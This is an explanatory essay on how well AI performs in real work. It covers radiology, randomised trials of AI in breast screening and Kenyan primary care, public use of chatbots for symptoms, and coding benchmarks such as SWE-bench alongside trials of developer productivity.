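*Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) reports that demand for radiologists has risen by 26% since Hinton's forecast and that nearly all of them use AI every day. Their average salary in 2025 was $571,000, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. In an interview for Diagnostic Imaging's *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology* (2026), the physician Phillip Koo recommended AI for coping with growing numbers of scans and too few staff.

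Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Radiologists' pay may be high partly because forecasts like Hinton's discouraged students from entering the field. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, but technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images. Still, hospitals would hardly be competing for radiologists if software had made them unnecessary.

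*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted his forecast about jobs was wrong. In 2025 he told The New York Times that the remark had been too broad and should have been limited to image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. It is fair to distinguish image analysis from the whole job, because software might read images better than radiologists without making radiologists unnecessary.

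Hinton was partly right about the trend in image reading but too optimistic about the date. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) lists systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and some that write a preliminary interpretation. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) covers new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. These claims need testing, but the Thai results show that software can already match specialists on at least one kind of image.

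The forecast about jobs would probably have failed even if the software had arrived on time. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, interpret images in light of the patient's history, discuss results with surgeons and use scans to guide biopsy needles. Zech and colleagues note that an X-ray alone cannot establish pneumonia, because the patient must also have the right symptoms. A program that detects only pneumonia will miss a broken rib on the same X-ray.

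The law also keeps doctors involved. Regulators have approved most imaging software for a narrow purpose, usually as an aid to a doctor who makes the final decision. If that doctor signs a report that misses a cancer, the patient can sue, so the doctor has good reason to check the image even if the software is usually right. Checking uses up some of the time the software saves. Regulators have allowed IDx-DR to give a result without a specialist, but only for one disease and one kind of photograph.

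Rising demand can use up the rest of the time saved. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading images, and AI cuts that time by 30%. Each scan then needs 18% less of a radiologist's time. If the number of scans grows by 25%, a hospital needs 2.5% more radiologists than before (0.82 × 1.25 = 1.025).

If students had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, fewer radiologists would also have qualified in the United States around 2025, because training there takes about nine years from the start of medical school. Wu adds that doctors can safely hand a task to a machine only if they understand the task well enough to notice the machine's mistakes, so trainees still have to learn to read images themselves.

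### A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening

Researchers in Sweden tested AI on radiologists' everyday work in a randomised trial, the kind IBM never ran for Watson for Oncology. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray) in the country's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas, but radiologists still made the decisions.

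Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. This is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because a system could raise that number by finding tiny tumours that would never have caused harm. If the system is finding harmful cancers, there should be fewer interval cancers.

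| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a substantial reduction or a modest increase. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% met that standard.

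The rise in sensitivity is clearer. Radiologists with AI caught about four in five of the cancers in their group, compared with about three in four without AI, and raised no more false alarms. The gain held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The AI is therefore less likely to have merely found more tumours that did not need treatment.

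AI also reduced the number of readings by about 44%, according to earlier results from the same trial. That would be a large benefit for a health service short of radiologists, even without any gain in sensitivity.

MASAI could detect these benefits because it compared radiologists who had the system with radiologists who did not, among women attending routine screening. Testing the software against a radiologist on old mammograms would have missed any effect of its advice on the radiologist's decisions. The trial did not show that AI saves lives, which would take a much longer study. The reduction in work also depends on the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so a clinic there would have no second reading to drop.

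## Language models that pass medical exams

The Swedish trial tested software built for one kind of image. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on huge amounts of text and can generate an answer to almost any written question. Researchers tested these models' medical knowledge with the exams that license doctors in the United States. The most widely used benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, and a human candidate needs about 60% to pass.

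Watson answered 42% of its exam-preparation questions correctly. Google later reported early passing scores of 67.6% for its model Flan-PaLM in December 2022 and 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2 the following May. Models now achieve "nearly perfect scores" on licensing exams, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

### What an exam question supplies

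A typical licensing question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, as did the exam-preparation questions IBM used to test Watson. A person at home with a stomach ache has to decide what to mention and has no list to choose from. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap".

The gap covers a large part of a doctor's work. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that doctors base 75–80% of diagnoses on the conversation with the patient.

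*MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that most of the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions came from the answer choices. In a second test, models and resident doctors (qualified doctors still training in a speciality) each had up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient. On 60 difficult cases, the doctors made the right diagnosis 48% of the time and the models 27%. The doctors also needed fewer turns, about seven compared with 12. The 27% is an average across the models, so the best model may have come closer to the doctors.

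### The Oxford study of the public

Andrew Bean, who also led the 2025 review of benchmark papers, tested in a randomised study at Oxford whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who consult it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each until they agreed on what the patient should do, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

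The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants said which health service they needed and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

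The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no participant involved.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with participants | Chose the right service, working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants did far worse than the models they were using. In all three groups, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right service about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of at most about 48%.

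The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours a model that offers several possibilities over a person who names one or two. But the scoring can't explain why people with a model did worse than people with a search engine, since the same rule applied to both groups.

Even with all the facts, the models themselves chose the right service only 56.3% of the time on average. Licensing exams heavily test the ability to match symptoms to an illness, but deciding how urgently someone needs help is a different skill.

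### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in about 69% when they relied on a participant's description. That loss of 26 percentage points occurred as information passed from the participant to the model. A larger loss, of at least 34 points, occurred as information passed back to the participant, after the model had already named a relevant condition.

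Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who told a model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, although the scenario described gallstones.

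Participants had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed confident.

Some of the mistakes came from the models. Two participants given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, described a bad headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in the light to GPT-4o. One received advice to rest in a dark room, and the other to go to an emergency department. The participant sent to the emergency department had added that the headache came on suddenly, a warning sign that a doctor would have asked about, but the other participant's description already called for urgent attention.

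The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. The study used only ten scenarios, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

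Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher who was not involved, told the newspaper that people may describe their own illnesses differently from invented ones. A real patient can say exactly where it hurts, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type carefully.

### Newer models and better interviews

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had since retired the model they tested and that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one specific configuration, which is sensible when a model may be obsolete before the results are published.

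Newer models have had mixed results in tests without human participants. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best, o1-mini, judged the urgency correctly 78% of the time. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health made that mistake in 52% of emergencies.

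The same paper examined 15,555 real health conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Roughly a third were questions about symptoms, conditions and care, and requests for general health information were the most common kind, so the Oxford task covers only part of what people ask. The share of conversations that the researchers rated high-risk rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Users weren't randomly assigned to models, so they may have taken more serious problems to the newer ones.

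Breda and colleagues tested a remedy for the first loss of information: having the model interview the user. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people used the Fitbit app to describe their real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google system, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. On average, the right diagnosis was among the first five 27.6% more often with those four versions.

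Doctors also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists. The system's lists were more accurate, with odds of 2.56 to 1 in its favour. But the doctors could not ask their own questions, which is a large part of their skill, and the correct answers were diagnoses users reported receiving. The result suggests that a model can collect the facts it needs from ordinary people. It does not show whether those people understand or follow the advice, which is where the Oxford participants had the most trouble.

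Another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), tested the model in an easier role, helping people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a chatbot specialised for this task or an ordinary one. People with the specialised version more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, but that does not mean their appointments went better.

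### Doctors with a model

Doctors should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 US doctors with diagnosis in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the reference sources. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients whose details were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them.

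The doctors listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and the next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which doctors had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, it scored 92%.

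That 92% comes from only three attempts at the six cases, and clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts. The grading also rewarded complete written answers, which a model can produce faster than a doctor with about nine minutes per case. Still, the doctors had the same summaries, and most of the model's advantage disappeared when doctors worked with it.

The trial did not test why. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists proposed explanations, including poor prompting and a tendency to dismiss suggestions that contradict a first impression, but stresses that they are still hypotheses. Poor prompting is a plausible explanation because the researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 in advance, whereas 29 of the 50 doctors had never used such models or used them less than once a month.

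Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays, where radiologists who used AI did no better than those who didn't and worse than the AI alone. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the software also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so part of its benefit did not depend on anyone accepting its advice.

Later trials found larger gains on other tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 doctors five cases with open-ended questions about what to do for the patient, and those with GPT-4 scored about six percentage points higher. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students tried to diagnose diseases of the joints and immune system, and put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases with a model and 32.4% without. One of the rarer diseases was recognised by 85.3% of the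 students with a model and none of those without. People who know less about a subject have more to gain, as the oncologists outside their speciality did with Watson.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

All of these trials used written cases. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tested a model with real patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. In 2024 Penda gave them a tool called AI Consult, which reviewed a patient's notes when the officer clicked a button. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored its correct advice.

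*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version in detail. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the notes, GPT-4o automatically checks it in the background, but the officer still makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the officer to acknowledge a serious problem before continuing.

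Penda had to do a lot of work to make the tool useful. In early tests, the advice came after officers had told patients what would happen next, so the developers moved the checks earlier. They also reduced the number of red alerts about incomplete medical histories and cut the average response time to under three seconds. But in the first month, officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see its output. Penda then introduced coaching and showed officers how they compared with their peers, and the number of unresolved alerts fell.

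Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025, after Penda had randomly assigned officers to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that more than half of the visits without the tool involved a treatment error, though these could be as minor as a missing follow-up plan.

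The doctors judged only what officers had written, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves the care. OpenAI also paid for the study, employed some of the researchers and selected the raters. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

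The next study at Penda focused on patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and persistent symptoms.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
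| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The table shows slightly more failures with the tool. The 23% is a reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, with a margin of error from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. But the estimate is weak evidence of a benefit because it changed direction after the adjustment.

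Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any real benefit is probably modest. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because so few primary care patients get worse.

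The officers' decisions did seem to improve. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan in notes written with the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, and the reviewers thought the officers' response was unjustified in 71.6%. As in the Oxford study, good advice often did not change what people did.

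Individual patients may still have benefited. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A 14-day measure of treatment failure could easily miss a benefit like that.

### HealthBench and what it leaves out

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark designed to be closer to real use than an exam. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model writes the next reply in each. Doctors wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and a language model checks whether the reply meets them. At the launch, GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's newer o3 scored 60%, so HealthBench could separate models that both did well on exams. GPT-4o was also the model in AI Consult,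 and it gave mostly sound advice in Nairobi despite its low HealthBench score.

HealthBench drops the multiple-choice format and includes vague or incomplete messages. But Breda and colleagues note that its examples are synthetic, and no user reads the model's reply and decides what to do. A model can earn credit for asking a good question without having to respond to a user's confused answer.

Automatic grading is another weakness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models could spot incomplete medical replies. The best result was an AUC of 0.66, on replies from HealthBench; guessing would score 0.5. When a model and a doctor agreed that a reply was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. Grading against HealthBench's specific criteria should be easier than making an open judgement of completeness. In the first Penda study, however,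 GPT-4.1 estimated that treatment errors fell by 22%, while doctors reviewing the same kind of notes found a 13% reduction.

Tests with simulated patients, such as MedRoundsQA, let the model ask questions and receive answers. They test its interviewing better than HealthBench does, but the Oxford results suggest that they poorly predict how real people will behave.

### What has changed since Watson

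Watson's medical version got more than half of its exam questions wrong, but language models now pass medical exams. They also cope better with free text, which the MD Anderson project failed to handle. AI Consult reads whatever a clinical officer types, although the notes from one clinic visit are much shorter and simpler than a cancer patient's record.

Adapting a system to local medicine has also become easier. Watson for Oncology often recommended drugs that foreign hospitals did not use or that patients could not afford. Penda added Kenyan guidelines to GPT-4o's prompt, along with an instruction not to recommend tests the clinics could not do.

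A better exam score does not make a patient mention the right symptom or an officer act on a red alert, so how people use a model needs separate tests. A more expensive system has to show more benefit in those tests to justify its cost. Watson for Oncology cost $200 to $1,000 per patient. Running the model in AI Consult cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that officers with the tool saved on antibiotics. Neither figure includes the engineering and coaching that Penda needed to make the tool work.

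## Coding benchmarks and software work

Programmers, unlike doctors, can often check their work in seconds by running tests, small programs that compare what a piece of code does with what it should do. AI researchers can use the same tests to grade a model, so they can build benchmarks from real programming jobs without paying experts to mark every answer.

### One bug report, step by step

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Developers keep each project's code on the website GitHub in a repository, a shared folder with a record of every change. Users report bugs there in posts called issues. A developer who fixes a bug submits the new code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version.

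One task comes from Django, software for building websites. When someone logs in, Django looks up the username in a database. Somebody reported that it ran this search even when it had received no username and could not find anyone. A developer fixed the bug by adding two lines that stop the login function if the username or password is missing.

A model attempts the task in four steps:

1. It receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It does not see the tests or the human solution.
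2. It finds the relevant code and writes a patch, a set of changes to the files.
3. The benchmark software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once someone has fixed the bug, so here it has to detect the needless search. The second set passed before the human fix as well as after it, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

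The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the setup realistic because the model receives what a maintainer would see. That makes SWE-bench more realistic than most of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, few of which used complete real-world tasks.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted a reliable coding benchmark for safety reasons as well as for comparing products. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the "medium" risk level in the company's safety policy. The original SWE-bench could underestimate models' abilities. Some tests required details that were not in the issue, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed because of how the computer was set up.

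OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The score soon became a standard part of model launches. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs that found external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

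By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the remaining tasks were responsible for the slowdown, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults.

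| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the issue, so a correct fix with another name fails |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The issue describes one bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two others |
| Other | 5.1% | |

These percentages apply to tasks that were difficult for o3, so they overstate the share of faulty tasks in the benchmark as a whole. But even if every task outside the audit is sound, 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% were flawed. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%, so the leading models had almost no room left for legitimate improvement.

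The other problem was contamination, because SWE-bench takes its tasks from public repositories and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task over 15 rounds and draw out anything they had memorized. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the two lines added to fix the Django login bug when given the task's reference number and part of the issue's title. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another Django task and its solution from the reference number alone.

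GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. Contamination thus let the model pass a faulty test using information that a newcomer to the project could not have worked out.

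The questioning established that the models had seen some of the answers, but it can't show how many points this added to their scores. Because faulty tests lower scores while contamination raises them, nobody can say whether 80.9% was too high or too low. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

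Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents, supervised by a researcher, identified 200 broken tasks and human engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

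If that is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this fault more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which could account for most of the passes on broken tasks. Memory or lucky guesses could account for the rest. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its conclusion without listing the broken tasks, so outsiders can't exclude them and recalculate the scores.

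### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even perfect tests check only what the code does. Maintainers may have to work with a patch for years, so they also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them (METR, 2026). The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. All but 31 had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 of the human fixes that the projects had originally merged and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

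The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, although the same project had accepted all of them before. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points, which implies a range of about 19 to 30. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

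Many of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's style. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem, and the tests had missed these faults.

Rising scores were also a poor guide to which new models wrote more acceptable code. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Claude 4 Opus's patches. Many of the additional patches worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more tasks than Claude 4 Opus, and its main improvement was in code quality.

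The comparison put the models at an important disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers disregarded the absence of new tests, which they would normally expect a developer to supply.

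METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. That result is weak, with a standard error of 5.5 points, and it largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that led the field when they were released.

The tasks were also small. The human fixes in METR's sample changed an average of 17 lines of code. In an earlier review, METR examined tasks that averaged more than 500 lines, closer to what a developer might spend days on. But that review covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff judged the code.

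### The 2025 trial of developers' speed

A patch that needs more work can still save time if correcting it is quicker than starting from scratch. METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified without help.

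The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) reports this result in its account of a later trial. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The true slowdown may have been very small, since the interval begins at 2%. But the result rules out the speed-up the developers thought they had experienced, at least on average. This is a problem for any company that judges a coding tool by asking staff whether they feel more productive.

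The amount of code that AI produces may be one reason for the slowdown. Kwa reports that developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, and someone has to read them. Lack of practice with the tools also contributed. These developers also knew their projects well, so, like the breast cancer specialists who tried Watson, they had less to gain than newcomers.

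SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can finish a task alone. It doesn't count the time a developer spends writing instructions, waiting, checking the result and sometimes discarding it, so a score of 50% would have been a very poor estimate of how much of these 16 people's work AI would do.

### When developers refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with better tools and more people. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected more than 800 tasks.

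| Trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The direction of the estimated effect had changed, but both new intervals include zero. METR also considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some would not join a study that required them to give it up for half their tasks. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others.

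Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join the trial told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said that AI could finish some tasks in two hours that would otherwise take 20, and that having to do one by hand would be painful.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 15 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the results will show no time saved.

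Developers can to some extent tell in advance which tasks AI will help with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Other problems were harder to correct. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long each task had taken. Some did not complete the tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before, and that the true benefit was larger than its estimates, but it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much larger.

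METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and the goal was unusually clear because a program's speed is easy to measure. It also compared only the two models, so it can't show how much time either one saves over working without AI.

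### The queue for review

A developer who writes code twice as fast may not double the amount of finished software a company can release. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined 300 million work records from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare how work changed at firms that had just adopted them with how it changed at firms that had not yet done so.

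Coding became more productive with both AI assistants and agents, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With agents, the main obstacle was review. Colleagues took longer to check each change, left more comments and sent a larger share back for revision.

If a team's senior engineers can review 40 changes a week, and agents allow everyone else to submit 80, the team will release only 40. It will release fewer if each change takes longer to check. The maintainers in METR's study had complained about the same kind of code that probably slowed these reviewers down. Firms choose when to adopt AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covers ordinary commercial work on a much larger scale than any trial has.

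### AI-written code at the leading laboratories

Developers adopted AI despite doubts about whether it saved time. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Anthropic's models wrote only a few per cent of the company's merged code. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Rising SWE-bench scores were a good sign that this was coming, even though the exact scores meant little by the end.

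AI companies are not typical, because they have the best models and strong reasons to use them. METR estimated that Claude Code made about 4% of all code changes on GitHub in early 2026. Anthropic's figure also covers merged code, which may have been corrected several times. SWE-bench doesn't allow for such corrections, which in this case made the models look less useful than they were. A model can write most of a company's code even if a maintainer would reject its first attempt, as long as somebody tells it what to change.

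Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa tried to work out what this meant for the amount of research a person gets done. The simplest version of the calculation is

*U* = *M*^β

where *U* is the growth in a researcher's total output, *M* is the growth in code and β is the share of working time that coding took up before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code, and that extra code is worth less and less if the rest of the work does not keep pace.

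Several things could make the true figure lower. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If the new code is also 1.83 times as wordy as the old, roughly the middle of the range from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR used AI to build a chart of how all the tasks in a project depended on each other. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but some of those colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

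When researchers work faster, the whole company speeds up by less, because experiments still have to wait for computers. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which researchers who got 2.8 times as much done would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its progress.

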